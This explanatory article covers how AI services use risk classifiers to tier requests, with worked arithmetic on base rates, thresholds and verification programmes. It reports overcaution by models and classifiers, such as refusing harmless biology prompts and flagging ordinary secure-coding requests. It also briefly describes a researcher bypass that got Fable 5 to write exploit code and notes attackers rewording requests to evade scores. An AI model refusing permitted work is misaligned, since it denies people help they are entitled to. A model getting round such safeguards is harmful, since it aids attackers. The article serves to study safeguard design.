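# When risk classifiers decide which safety rules apply to an AI request

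## What a risk classifier decides and how it can be wrong

A risk classifier is an automated system that scores a request to an AI service, or a whole exchange, for potential harm. Companies run classifiers alongside their large models because a model that can explain a blood test to a patient may also be able to help someone make a weapon, and people can't read millions of requests a day before the model answers them. The score places the request in a risk tier, one of several ordered categories that each have their own rules. In the lowest tier, the model answers the request. In higher tiers, the service may pass the request to a weaker model, refuse it, hold it for a human reviewer or suspend the account that sent it.

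A request in the wrong tier gets the wrong rules. Over-enforcement means applying stricter rules than the correct tier calls for, and under-enforcement means applying laxer ones. Any large service makes both errors daily, but it usually over-enforces far more often.

### From request to rules

The classifier is often an AI model itself, smaller than the one it guards. In *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, describes how it makes one. Staff write a "constitution", a set of rules that separate restricted content from allowed content. They produce training examples from those rules, train the classifier on them and test whether it still catches what it should.

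In the simplest design, the trained classifier gives each new request a score, say between 0 and 1, and the developer sets a threshold in advance, perhaps 0.8. A request that scores 0.3 stays in the ordinary tier, and one that scores 0.9 goes into the tier above. Only the tier affects how a request is treated, so requests that score 0.81 and 0.99 get the same treatment. The developer can create more tiers by adding thresholds.

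A classifier can score much more text than the user's question. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, the checks on Fable models cover everything the model reads, including files, search results and its memory of earlier chats, so text that the user never typed can cause a flag. A classifier can also stop an answer partway through.

That help page covers Claude Fable 5, Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2, the current version in late 2026. On all three, flagged requests in certain areas, including biology, go to a less capable Claude Opus model. This is called a fallback. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that Opus 4.8 handled all such requests at the launch in June. Opus 5 now handles those on biology, and Opus 4.8 still handles those on offensive hacking techniques.

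OpenAI has also used a classification to choose the model. In September 2025 Nick Turley, its head of ChatGPT, said that ChatGPT had begun switching models mid-chat when the conversation turned to sensitive or emotional topics (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). The switch was temporary and applied message by message. According to OpenAI's *Keeping Users Safe in the Age of AI* (2025), ChatGPT switched to either reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, or the faster GPT-5 Instant.

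This routing dates from 2025. OpenAI retired GPT-5 from ChatGPT in February 2026, according to its *GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT*. By August, a single model was giving paying subscribers both quick replies and replies that involve longer reasoning, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI drops ChatGPT text chat limits for free users* (2026). OpenAI's newer *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes a different method, in which a specially trained model writes short notes on earlier signs of danger and ChatGPT uses those notes when it answers later messages.

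In its guide to safety checks, OpenAI tells outside developers, who use its models through a programming interface (API), "We classify requests to GPT-5 into risk thresholds." The sentence still names GPT-5, but the sample code beside it calls GPT-6.1 Terra, a much newer model. An organisation that repeatedly reaches the high thresholds gets an error, then a warning, and then loses access. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, which covers models as recent as GPT-6 Cyber, also ties limits on access to defined thresholds of suspicious activity.

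### How an error spreads

A risk classifier assigns each request a tier, which determines the safety rules that apply. Whereas a spam filter's mistake affects only the email it misjudged, a mistake in the tier affects every later safeguard that depends on it.

A single wrong flag can change which model answers a user's later questions and which further checks apply to them. Suppose a classifier on Fable 5.2 wrongly flags a student's biology question. The Claude app re-runs the question on Opus 5, shows a notice and stays on Opus 5 for the rest of the conversation. The student can switch back manually, but the original question is still in the conversation and may set off the same classifier again. Opus 5 also runs its own classifiers, as Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains, and some flagged requests about hacking go from Opus 5 to Opus 4.8.

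Errors can also affect later conversations. OpenAI explains in its help page on extra checks for GPT-5.6 that many requests flagged as potentially risky can lead to additional checks on every request from the account, including those unrelated to hacking or biology. The checks are temporary, but new flags extend them. Someone whose legitimate work resembles an attack may therefore wait longer for help with unrelated tasks, such as editing a spreadsheet.

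The effects of under-enforcement are less visible. When the classifier puts a dangerous request in the ordinary tier, the request goes to the strongest model, no extra check runs and no reviewer sees it. The request also adds nothing to the record of flags that might have drawn attention to the account. If the service runs a second, more careful check only on flagged requests, that check can release harmless requests flagged by mistake, but however good it is, it can't catch dangerous requests that the classifier passed, because it never receives them. Only safeguards that apply regardless of tier, such as the model's own training to refuse, can still stop those requests.

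### The four outcomes

A single threshold creates two tiers, ordinary and flagged, and a classification has four possible outcomes. A true positive is a dangerous request that the classifier flags, and a false negative is a dangerous request that it misses. A false positive is a harmless request that it flags, and a true negative is a harmless request that it leaves alone. With more than two tiers, each threshold has its own set of these four outcomes.

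Imagine a service that handles 10 million requests a day, of which 100 are dangerous. Its classifier catches 95% of the dangerous ones and wrongly flags 0.05% of the harmless ones. The numbers are invented, but round enough to follow:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 95 (true positives) | 5 (false negatives) | 100 |
| Harmless | about 5,000 (false positives) | about 9,994,900 (true negatives) | 9,999,900 |
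| Total | about 5,095 | about 9,994,905 | 10,000,000 |

Each of the usual rates is one number in this table divided by another, and most confusion about classifiers comes from dividing by the wrong number.

- The base rate is the share of all requests that are in fact dangerous: 100 in 10 million, or 0.001%.
- The false negative rate is the share of dangerous requests that the classifier fails to flag: 5 in 100, or 5%. Engineers often give the complement, 95%, and call it recall.
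- The false positive rate is the share of harmless requests that the classifier flags: about 5,000 in 9,999,900, or 0.05%.
- Precision is the share of flagged requests that are in fact dangerous: 95 in about 5,095, or a little under 2%.
- The flag rate is the share of all requests that the classifier flags, rightly or wrongly: here about 0.051%.

All of these figures depend on a definition of which requests are dangerous, which varies by developer. Anthropic defines a false positive as a classifier firing on content outside the scope of its rules. Advanced virology is within that scope because the same knowledge can be used for vaccines and weapons. If the classifier flags a question about it from a well-meaning virologist, Anthropic counts the flag as correct, while a critic who judges by the asker's intentions would count it as a false positive. The two could report very different false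 positive rates for the same traffic, so a rate means little unless the definition is given with it.

### Why most flags are wrong

The classifier in the example puts 99.95% of requests in the right tier, but about 98% of its flags are mistakes. It wrongly flags only a tiny fraction of harmless requests, but there are so many of them that the false flags far outnumber the 95 correct ones.

The effect is easiest to see in odds. Before the classifier runs, there are 99,999 harmless requests for every dangerous one. A dangerous request is 1,900 times as likely to draw a flag as a harmless one (95% divided by 0.05%), which is strong evidence by most standards. It is still too weak for odds this long: 99,999 divided by 1,900 leaves about 53 harmless requests for every dangerous one among the flags. In general, if *b* is the base rate, *r* the share of dangerous requests caught and *f* the false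 positive rate,

precision = *b* × *r* / (*b* × *r* + (1 − *b*) × *f*).

When danger is rare, precision depends mostly on the false positive rate, *f*. If the classifier caught all 100 dangerous requests instead of 95, precision would rise only from 1.9% to just under 2%. For half of the flags to be correct, the false positive rate would have to drop about 53-fold, to roughly one harmless request in 105,000. Overall accuracy is not a useful measure here, because a classifier that never flagged anything would be right 99.999% of the time, more often than the one in the example.

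OpenAI faced the same problem when it tried to find users in distress. In a footnote to *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), it compares the task to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. The company writes that it has to tolerate some false positives to catch a useful share of the real cases.

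In the same document, OpenAI estimated that about 0.01% of messages showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.05% showed signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. These messages come from people who may need help and are not dangerous requests in the sense of the running example, but the same arithmetic applies. The next table keeps the example's error rates and changes only the base rate, which is hypothetical in the last row.

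| Base rate | Cases in 10 million | Caught | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001% (running example) | 100 | 95 | about 5,000 | 1.9% |
| 0.01% (OpenAI's estimate for psychosis or mania) | 1,000 | 950 | about 5,000 | 16% |
| 0.05% (OpenAI's estimate for suicidal thoughts or intent) | 5,000 | 4,750 | about 5,000 | 49% |
| 1% | 100,000 | 95,000 | about 4,950 | 95% |

With the same error rates, a classifier's flags can go from nearly always wrong to nearly always right as the share of dangerous requests rises. Precision measured on a test set in which half the examples are dangerous is therefore almost useless for estimating precision on live traffic. The base rate is also uncertain. OpenAI warns that its estimates may change materially as its methods improve, and they depend on whether one counts messages or users. It estimated that signs of psychosis or mania appeared in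 0.01% of messages but among 0.07% of the users active in a given week.

Improving a classifier helps, but most of its flags can still be wrong even after a large improvement. When Anthropic retrained Fable 5's biology classifier in August 2026, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85% in its tests. This figure measures the change in the flag rate, and Anthropic did not publish the classifier's precision before or after retraining. In the running example, cutting flags by 85% while keeping all 95 catches would reduce the day's flags from about 5,095 to about 764. Precision would rise to 12%, so about seven in eight flags would still be on harmless requests.

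How much false flags matter depends on what a flag triggers. In the example, a harmless request has a 1 in 2,000 chance of being flagged, and few users will mind if the only result is an answer from a somewhat weaker model. If a person spent two minutes reviewing each flag, 5,095 flags would take about 170 hours a day, nearly all of it spent on harmless requests. Suspending accounts after a single flag would punish about 53 harmless users for each dangerous one. Consistent with this, OpenAI tells users on its help page about extra checks that seeing a safety message does not in itself mean the company has found a violation.

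Waiting for repeated flags, as OpenAI's API rules do, helps less than it may seem to, because a classifier's errors on requests from the same account are rarely independent. A toxicologist whose first question looks suspicious will probably ask a similar second one, and the classifier will probably make the same mistake again. Suppose one account in 100,000 is dangerous, and two requests from the same account are flagged. If the errors were independent, the second flag would raise the probability that the account is dangerous from 2% to about 97%. When the errors repeat, the second flag adds little to the first, and 97% is far too high for the users whose honest work lies closest to the threshold.

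## Defining the tiers and the rules each one triggers

A developer who wants to sort requests into tiers must first write down what belongs in each tier and how the service will handle those requests. The two decisions depend on each other. Confusing two categories that trigger the same rule doesn't affect the user, but no single rule will suit a category that covers both a homework question and a weapons recipe. The classifier must also be able to learn the categories. It reads text, so it will make errors on any category that depends on something outside the text, such as the sender's purpose.

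### Fable 5's four cyber categories

When Anthropic redeployed Fable 5 in 2026, it published a detailed list of what its cybersecurity classifiers should and should not stop. Cybersecurity requests are hard to classify because many are dual use, meaning the same request can serve legitimate or harmful purposes. A company scanning its own code for weaknesses needs the same skill as an attacker looking for a way in. Anthropic sorts cyber requests into four categories, from the most clearly dangerous to the most clearly harmless.

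| Category | Examples | Intended handling on Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware and other malware, sabotage of power or water systems, moving stolen data out of a network | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing (trying to break into a system, with permission, to find its weaknesses), writing exploits (code that takes advantage of a flaw), finding flaws that other widely available models can't find | Block until Anthropic can limit access to known legitimate users |
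| Low-risk dual use | Scanning publicly accessible systems, finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
| Benign use | Secure coding, debugging, installing patches, taking malware apart to study it, education | Allow; any block is probably a mistake |

The first two categories currently trigger the same fallback to an Opus model, but Anthropic could later open the high-risk dual-use category to security professionals once it knows who they are, because they do such work every day. Anthropic concedes that defenders also use some of the prohibited techniques, but it prohibits those techniques anyway because they do great harm and are common in real attacks. The border between the two categories therefore depends on how Anthropic weighs harm against benefit, and reasonable people could draw it elsewhere.

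The boundary within vulnerability finding, the search for flaws in software, is harder for a classifier to learn. On Fable 5, the category depended on whether other widely available models could find the same flaw. If a programmer pastes in a file and asks for any security bugs, the request doesn't indicate whether the file contains a simple bug or one that only a top expert would spot. The correct label for the same request also changes as other models improve, so training examples go out of date.

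Anthropic moved this border in September 2026. According to its *Made with Fable 5.1*, Fable 5.1 may look for vulnerabilities but not write exploits for them. Penetration testing and the scanning of compiled programs still go to Opus models. Anthropic told users of Claude Code, its programming tool, to expect about 60% fewer interventions per session from the cyber classifiers. Part of that drop came from allowing requests that Anthropic had previously meant to block. Anyone comparing the classifiers' error rates before and after the change would first have to relabel the old requests under the new rules.

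### Three tiers for biology

The biosecurity organisation SecureBio drew up its own categories for biology and built a public test around them. Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026), in *BioTIER*, divide biological requests into three sets, each with its own access rule:

- **Catastrophe Avoidance** (249 prompts) covers a narrow group of the most dangerous topics, such as obtaining live high-risk pathogens. Models should refuse these for general users, and even biosecurity specialists would need extra vetting.
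- **Biomedical dual-use research of concern** (149 prompts) covers work that legitimate scientists do but that others could misuse, such as general methods for engineering viruses. Models should refuse the public and answer verified researchers.
- **Related Biology** (144 prompts) covers harmless questions, including "close-to-boundary" ones that touch on risky topics only in general terms. Models should always answer.

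Fifteen experts with PhDs wrote the 542 prompts by hand, and a prompt entered the test only if the reviewers reached consensus on it over three rounds. The experts varied the length, tone and framing so that a model could not do well just by reacting to words like "weaponization". The researchers gave each prompt to 52 models ten times. Three smaller models judged by majority vote whether each reply contained what the prompt asked for. A reply that did so but added a warning still counted as an answer.

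The models differed widely on the 398 prompts they should refuse when a member of the public asks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 96.4% of them, and DeepSeek-V3.1 refused 5.6%. Most models answered more than 98% of the harmless prompts, but Sonnet 4.6 answered only 76.3% and Claude Opus 4.7 only 78.7%. Sonnet 4.6 under-enforced on 3.6% of the risky prompts and over-enforced on 23.7% of the harmless ones.

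That second figure is weak evidence of how often ordinary users were refused. Ten of the 24 harmless themes are deliberately close to the boundary, and the strictest models' wrong refusals were mostly in those ten. A typical day's biology questions would include far more schoolwork and far fewer questions about the history of bioweapons than this set does.

A service can also become stricter about dangerous requests without refusing many more harmless ones. Between May and July 2026, the share of risky prompts that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused rose from 45.5% to 73.5%, while its score on harmless prompts changed by no more than about two percentage points. None of its refusals in May came from an API filter, but nearly all of them did in July. BioTIER tests the whole service and counts a filter's block and the model's own refusal alike, but this shift suggests that the filter caused most of the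 increase.

Over the same weeks, GPT-5.5 fell from 67.2% to 52.3% and Grok 4.20 from 80.2% to 68.0%. Neither model's name changed, so a score needs a date as well as a model name. Most of these models have since had successors, but weak refusal remained common late in the year. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), published in November, gives Beam a score of 64.6% on the same risky prompts, second among 13 models. At least twelve of the models therefore answered more than a third of the prompts.

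### From written rules to training data

A list of categories is too short to train a classifier on. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes how developers expand the list into a constitution, a set of written rules, and then use AI models to turn those rules into examples. A "helpful-only" model, one without the usual training to refuse, writes requests that span the categories, and another model filters out any refusals. The developers then create more examples by translating and paraphrasing the existing ones, varying the instructions around them and wrapping them in known jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model past its safeguards. These changes preserve the meaning, so each new version keeps the label of the original. Finally, the developers train the classifier on all the examples.

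The generating model writes each example to fit a rule, so the rule determines the label and nobody has to judge the examples one by one. If a rule in the constitution contains a mistake, every example written from it will contain the same mistake.

The rules for allowed content need as much care as the rules for restricted content. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), which presents an open classifier for harmful prompts, uses the constitution to describe both. The paper names legitimate contexts such as journalism, victim support and historical discussion, and uses them to generate harmless examples that share their topic and vocabulary with harmful ones. Without these examples in its training data, a classifier can score well by learning to treat the word "virus" as suspicious, and it will then flag patients who ask about a flu virus.

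Another method skips the training examples and has a large language model read the rules each time it classifies a conversation. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) uses a separate constitution for each category, and the one for harassment runs to more than 300 lines. Each rule settles a borderline case. A developer can change such a document in an afternoon, but the model has to process all of it every time. *Constitutional Classifiers* favours trained classifiers partly because they need much less computation.

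### Finding the source of an error

When a request ends up in the wrong tier, the cause may be the category, the reference label or the classifier, and each fault needs a different repair. A reference label is the judgment, by experts or a stronger model, that a developer uses to mark the classifier's output right or wrong.

Fable 5's first biology classifier used a category that was too broad. Anthropic launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked because narrowing the rules first would have delayed the release by weeks or months. When a patient asked about a lab result and got an answer from Opus, the classifier had applied its rules correctly, so more training on the same rules would not have prevented the fallback. Anthropic instead rewrote the constitution to specify in detail which benign uses were allowed, took comments from experts inside and outside the company, and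 generated new training data from the result. The retrained classifier reduced biology fallbacks by 85%.

A category can also be too narrow, and BioTIER contains a probable example. One high-risk theme, which the researchers leave unnamed for safety, accounted for 42–45% of the risky prompts that the four strictest models wrongly answered. Most of the 52 models answered every prompt in it. This concentration across many developers' models suggests that their rules left the subject out, since occasional misreadings would have spread the errors over many themes.

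A reference label is disputed when competent people put the same request in different tiers. Companies also tier the same uses differently. Anthropic lists incident response and malware analysis as benign uses open to everybody, while OpenAI lists them among the main uses of an access tier that requires approval. A classifier trained on examples labelled under both policies would learn a rough average of the two.

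Even simple labelling questions produce some disagreement. BioTIER's three AI judges were unanimous on about 96% of the answers they graded, which Marshall and colleagues describe as similar to their results from comparing human and model scoring. The judges only had to decide whether a reply gave the requested information. Deciding how dangerous a request is takes more expertise and leaves more room for opinion, so disagreement about tiers is probably higher than the judges' 4%.

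Consensus rules hide some of this disagreement. BioTIER's experts kept only the prompts they could agree on, which makes the test's labels less ambiguous but removes the cases that divide experts. Live traffic contains those cases, so a classifier will probably do worse there than on the test. A very detailed constitution has a related weakness, because two labellers who follow the same bad rule will agree on the wrong label.

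The third fault is a classifier that misreads a clear category. Secure coding is on Anthropic's benign list, but the security specialist Matt Suiche found in June 2026 that just asking Fable 5 to "write secure code" triggered its safeguards, according to SC Media's *Mythos-level Fable model released to public*. Debugging is also on the list, and Anthropic acknowledges in *Redeploying Fable 5* that a new classifier flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic attributes such blocks to its safety margin, the band of probably harmless requests that it chooses to flag to miss fewer dangerous ones. But a wider margin catches secure coding only if the classifier scores some secure-coding requests close to real attacks, and better training could separate those scores.

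A team can usually tell the three faults apart by asking several experts to apply the written rule to the request separately, without seeing the classifier's verdict. If the experts disagree about the tier, the label is in dispute and the rule needs clarifying. If they all assign the same tier as the classifier but think the outcome is absurd, the category is at fault. If they all agree on a different tier, the classifier misclassified the request.

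### What the text cannot settle

Some errors would remain even with perfect categories, undisputed labels and a classifier that never misread a request. Suppose 1,000 people send the same request, word for word, for code that exploits a known flaw, and 700 of them have permission to test the target system while 300 plan to break into it. A classifier that reads only the text can't tell them apart. If it always flags the request, it wrongly flags 700 people, and if it never does, it misses 300 attackers, so it can't make fewer than 300 errors.

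In general, let *q* be the fraction of senders who are malicious, and let the classifier flag the request with some probability *p*. It errs on honest senders whom it flags and on malicious senders whom it passes, so its expected share of errors is

*p*(1 − *q*) + (1 − *p*)*q* = *q* + *p*(1 − 2*q*).

The error rate is linear in *p*, so it is lowest either at *p* = 0, where the classifier never flags the request and the rate is *q*, or at *p* = 1, where it always does and the rate is 1 − *q*. No classifier that reads only the text can err on fewer than min(*q*, 1 − *q*) of the senders, even with a larger model or more training data. This limit is highest, at one half, when honest and malicious senders are equally common, and close to zero when nearly everyone sends the request for the same reason.

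The formula counts both kinds of error equally, but few developers would do so. If only 20 of the 1,000 senders were malicious, letting everyone through would produce the fewest errors. A developer who considered one successful attack far worse than many refusals might still block all 1,000. Anthropic takes roughly this position on high-risk dual use.

If a tier is defined by content instead of intent, as Anthropic does for virology, a classifier that flags all 1,000 copies counts as making no errors, even though the 700 honest testers still don't get an answer.

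To lower the minimum number of errors, the service needs information that distinguishes honest senders from malicious ones. Anthropic identifies the missing facts by asking "who is doing the work, and under what authorization?" A claim of permission in the prompt isn't enough, because attackers can make the same claim. A check that is hard to fake can help a great deal. Suppose 600 of the 700 honest testers and 10 of the 300 attackers pass an identity check. If the service answers everyone who passed and blocks everyone else, it wrongly answers 10 attackers and blocks 100 honest testers, so the minimum falls from 300 errors to 110.

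When attackers are rarer, the check can help without lowering the minimum number of errors. In the case with 20 attackers among 1,000 senders, suppose that 600 of the 980 honest people and one attacker pass the check. The minimum stays at 20 errors, because letting everyone through would still miss only 20 attackers. But a service that had been blocking everyone can now answer 600 more honest people while missing one attacker.

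### Checking who is asking

Anthropic and OpenAI both run verification programmes of this kind. Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program is for researchers in biology and medicine, and its Cyber Verification Program is for security teams. Members can get access to Claude Mythos, the same underlying model as Claude Fable but with more permissive safeguards. On Fable 5.1, a question about drug development goes to an Opus model, but in the life sciences programme, Mythos 5.1 can answer it under safeguards meant for professional research. All other safeguards stay in place. The life sciences programme also covers Opus and Sonnet models. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, both groups can now apply for the newest Mythos model, which is available to vetted organisations.

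OpenAI's programme for security work, now called Daybreak, began as Trusted Access for Cyber. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reported in April that the company planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams, and that it was shifting its focus from what models can do to who uses them. Daybreak has two levels. Individuals and organisations can apply for Blue, which is for defensive tasks such as analysing malware and validating patches. Only businesses and other organisations can apply for Red, which is for authorised security assessments and vulnerability research.

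Approved users get "reduced refusals" only on certain models, and only when they have switched Daybreak on for the request. On GPT-6.2 Astra, for example, only Red members get reduced refusals, while Blue members face the same safeguards as everyone else. GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised model, requires a further approval. Even then, OpenAI may block a request that looks offensive or too ambiguous. The programme covers only systems that the user owns or has explicit permission to test.

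The most common objection is that some people who do honest work can't get access. An individual who wants Blue must be an adult with a paid plan and a physical security key, and must pass an identity check. Daybreak isn't available in every region. OpenAI doesn't explain the checks behind a denial, and its support staff can't overturn one. The company also apologised to some individual members for removing their access and making them reapply, with no guarantee of approval, after it corrected a technical fault in its verification process.

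Biologists face similar barriers. When Mythos 5.1 came out in September 2026, Anthropic offered it only to a set of US organisations. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* admits select institutions that have service agreements with the company. An independent researcher, or a student at a small foreign university, may therefore be held to the general public's rules for work that a colleague at a large laboratory can do freely. Verification in effect adds a second classifier, which sorts people and has its own false positives and false negatives.

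Verification also requires users to give up some privacy. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* describes a government ID check for individuals. Anthropic keeps data from Mythos models for 30 days by default to monitor for misuse, which may be a problem for a company working on an unpublished drug. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* notes that the 30-day window matches one in a White House framework for sharing new models with the government, and warns of "potential government visibility". The matching period does not show that officials receive any customer's data. Anthropic is developing a system that would store the data on the customer's infrastructure and still run automated checks on it.

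A verified account is also worth stealing, because whoever controls it gets the looser rules. OpenAI requires the physical key because the passkey on it can't be copied to another device. For GPT-6 Cyber, it also accepts API requests only from approved network addresses. In a 2025 report on its safeguards, Anthropic said it manually vetted users it exempted from certain classifiers, including their information security. It also said it paid outside firms to watch black markets for leaked credentials.

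These measures protect the account but can't show what its rightful owner intends. In September 2026 Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who used Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons (CBS News, *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*, 2026). Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, counts five such cases. Checking professional credentials alone would not have screened these people out, so a service still has to examine what its verified users ask for.

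## Setting the threshold and combining classifiers

For both verified users and everyone else, the developer must decide how suspicious a request has to look before it moves up a tier. A threshold of 0.5, which flags any request more likely to be dangerous than not, is right only if missing a request for a weapon does no more harm than flagging a homework question.

### The cost rule

Suppose for now that the classifier's score is the true probability, *p*, that a request is dangerous. Let C_FP be the cost of flagging a harmless request and C_FN the cost of missing a dangerous one, and let correct decisions cost nothing. A flag is a mistake only if the request is harmless, so flagging costs (1 − *p*) × C_FP on average. Letting the request through costs *p* × C_FN. Flagging is cheaper when

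*p* × C_FN > (1 − *p*) × C_FP,

which rearranges to

*p* > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

If a miss and a false flag are equally harmful, the threshold is one half. If a miss is 1,000 times as harmful as a false flag, the threshold is 1/1,001, or about 0.1%. Suppose 10,000 requests each have a 0.2% chance of being dangerous, so about 20 of them are. If one false flag counts as one unit of harm, flagging all the requests causes 9,980 units and letting them all through causes 20,000. If the chance is only 0.05%, about five requests are dangerous. Flagging them all then causes 9,995 units of harm and letting them through causes 5,000, so the service should answer them.

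A request right at the 0.1% threshold is harmless 1,000 times out of 1,001, so low precision doesn't prove that a threshold is wrong. The imaginary service that handles 10 million requests a day raises about 53 false flags for every correct one. If missing a harmful request is 1,000 times as bad as flagging a harmless one, the flags still avoid 95,000 units of harm while causing about 5,000 units of inconvenience.

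However, the rule has to hold for the last requests flagged, not just on average. Suppose the service lowers its threshold and catches two more dangerous requests a day, but also raises 5,000 more false flags. It now raises about 103 false flags per catch, still well below the ratio of 1,000. But at that ratio, the two extra catches are worth only 2,000 false flags, so the change did more harm than good.

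The base rate determines how much evidence a flag needs, even though it doesn't appear in the formula. If one request in 100,000 is dangerous, the text of a request must raise the odds of danger about 100-fold to reach the 0.1% threshold. If one in 10,000 is dangerous, a tenfold rise is enough. If 1% are dangerous, the average request is already over the threshold, so the service should flag every request that doesn't look clearly safer than average.

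### Three tiers and a cost matrix

With more than two tiers, the developer needs to set a penalty for each combination of what the system does and what the request actually is. In this invented matrix, one unit is the penalty for sending a harmless request to a weaker model.

| Action | Request is harmless | Request is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Answer with the strongest model | 0 | 1,000 |
| Fall back to a weaker model | 1 | 100 |
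| Refuse | 10 | 0 |

For each request, the service calculates the average loss from answering, falling back to the weaker model and refusing, then picks the option with the lowest. If the chance of danger is 1%, the average loss is 10 units for answering, about 2 for falling back and 9.9 for refusing, so the service sends the request to the weaker model. The thresholds are the probabilities of danger, *p*, at which two neighbouring options have the same average loss. Answering and falling back are equal at *p* = 1/901, about 0.11%, and falling back and refusing are equal at *p* = 9/109, about 8.3%.

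The width of the middle tier depends on how much safer the weaker model is. If it would do 900 units of damage when misused instead of 100, both thresholds are 1/101, about 1%, and the middle tier disappears. The service should then either answer or refuse.

There is little evidence on that gap. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes one comparison from Anthropic's testing, in which graders estimated how long it would take to reproduce biology teams' work without the model that had helped them. The estimate was 15 working days for teams helped by Claude Mythos 5.2 and 8.4 for those helped by Opus 5.5. If damage were proportional to time saved, which nobody has shown, the matrix entry for Opus 5.5 would be 560 units, and the fallback tier would cover only the range from about 0.2% to 1.6%.

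### Probabilities and costs that developers lack

The rule assumes a calibrated classifier, one for which about one in 1,000 requests scored at 0.1% is dangerous. Raw scores are rarely calibrated, partly because developers train classifiers on a much higher share of dangerous examples than live traffic contains. Suppose half the training examples are dangerous and the classifier is perfectly calibrated on similar data. If one in 100,000 live requests is dangerous, a score of 0.99 means a probability of only about 0.1%, and a score of 0.9 means less than 0.01%.

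A developer can make that correction with a line of arithmetic, but it works only if the training examples resemble real requests in everything except the mix of dangerous and harmless ones. Examples that a model wrote to fit a rule may well differ in other ways. Checking the correction is also slow, because experts would have to label about 10,000 requests scored near 0.1% to find ten dangerous ones.

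The harm from a false flag is even harder to estimate, because it varies by task. When Anthropic ran benchmarks on Fable 5.1 with its safeguards on, an Opus model usually took over the tasks that the safeguards interrupted. But on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, interrupted tasks scored zero. The same false flag can give one customer a slightly weaker answer and make another customer's whole automated job fail.

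Two people who agree on every fact about the classifier can still choose very different thresholds, because their estimates of how much worse a miss is than a false alarm can differ by several orders of magnitude. If a miss is 100 times worse, the threshold is about 1%. If it is a million times worse, the threshold is 0.0001%, a tenth of the running example's base rate, so the service should flag even a request of average risk.

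### Capping one error rate

A developer who can't decide how bad each kind of error is can instead cap one error rate and make the other as low as possible. In 1933 the statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proved which method does this. The service ranks requests by how many times more likely their text is to come from a dangerous request than from a harmless one, then flags requests from the top of the ranking until it reaches the cap.

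The cost rule and the cap rank requests in the same order and differ only in how many they flag, so every cap implies a cost ratio. If the last request flagged under a cap has a 0.02% chance of being dangerous, the developer is treating a miss as about 5,000 times as bad as a false flag. Calculating this ratio is useful because a cap that sounds reasonable may imply a ratio that nobody would defend.

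Capping the false positive rate is easier, since any service has plenty of harmless traffic to measure it on. It also keeps the volume of support tickets and reviews predictable. But if attackers became ten times as common, the cost rule would flag more requests, while a false positive cap of 0.05% would leave the threshold unchanged. Capping the false negative rate prioritizes safety but requires a collection of dangerous requests like those real attackers will send. With either cap, a rate measured on past traffic may not hold on future traffic unless the developer has a formal way to control it.

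### How wide to make the safety margin

Under the cost rule, there is a safety margin because missing a dangerous request is worse than blocking a safe one. If it is 1,000 times worse, the margin includes every request with a chance of danger between 0.1% and 50%. Anthropic writes that a request "has to look very clearly safe" to get through. It made the cybersecurity margin for Fable 5 much larger than at any earlier launch.

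Anthropic also gives a reason that the formula leaves out, which is that attackers rewrite requests to lower their scores. If the threshold is well within the range of scores that harmless requests get, a trick that lowers scores slightly only gets more harmless requests answered, and it takes a stronger trick to get dangerous ones answered.

A dispute in June 2026 tested this argument. Amazon researchers had found a way to get Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an exploit. Anthropic checked the report and found that less capable models, including Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, could identify the same flaws, so it classed the bypass as an intrusion into the margin. By then the US government, which knew of the report, had put export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic had suspended both for all users. They came back on July 1. If Anthropic's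 account is right, the bypass gave attackers nothing new but still led to the company's two best models being offline for more than two weeks. A miss can therefore harm the developer much more than anyone harms others with the answer.

The best argument for a wide margin at launch is that the realistic alternative was not having the new model at all. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, points out that without Fable, users would have had Opus for 100% of their requests, so getting Opus for 5% was still an improvement. This argument is persuasive for the average user but weak for a biologist, whose questions nearly all went to Opus. It also becomes weaker once the developer can narrow the margin without missing more attacks.

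A wide margin can drive users away. Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests between AI models, told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of these interventions (*Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, 2026). Some of them may move to services with weaker safeguards. C_FP should include any such loss, but the developer can't see from its flags which requests people have stopped sending.

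A wide margin does not always lead to more false flags than before. The *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 says that Anthropic chose a wider margin for cybersecurity because the model was more capable. This is consistent with the cost rule, under which the margin should widen when a miss becomes more harmful. Fable 5.1 still had fewer false positives than Fable 5 did at launch, partly because its rules now allowed vulnerability searches.

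### Retuning Fable 5's biology classifier

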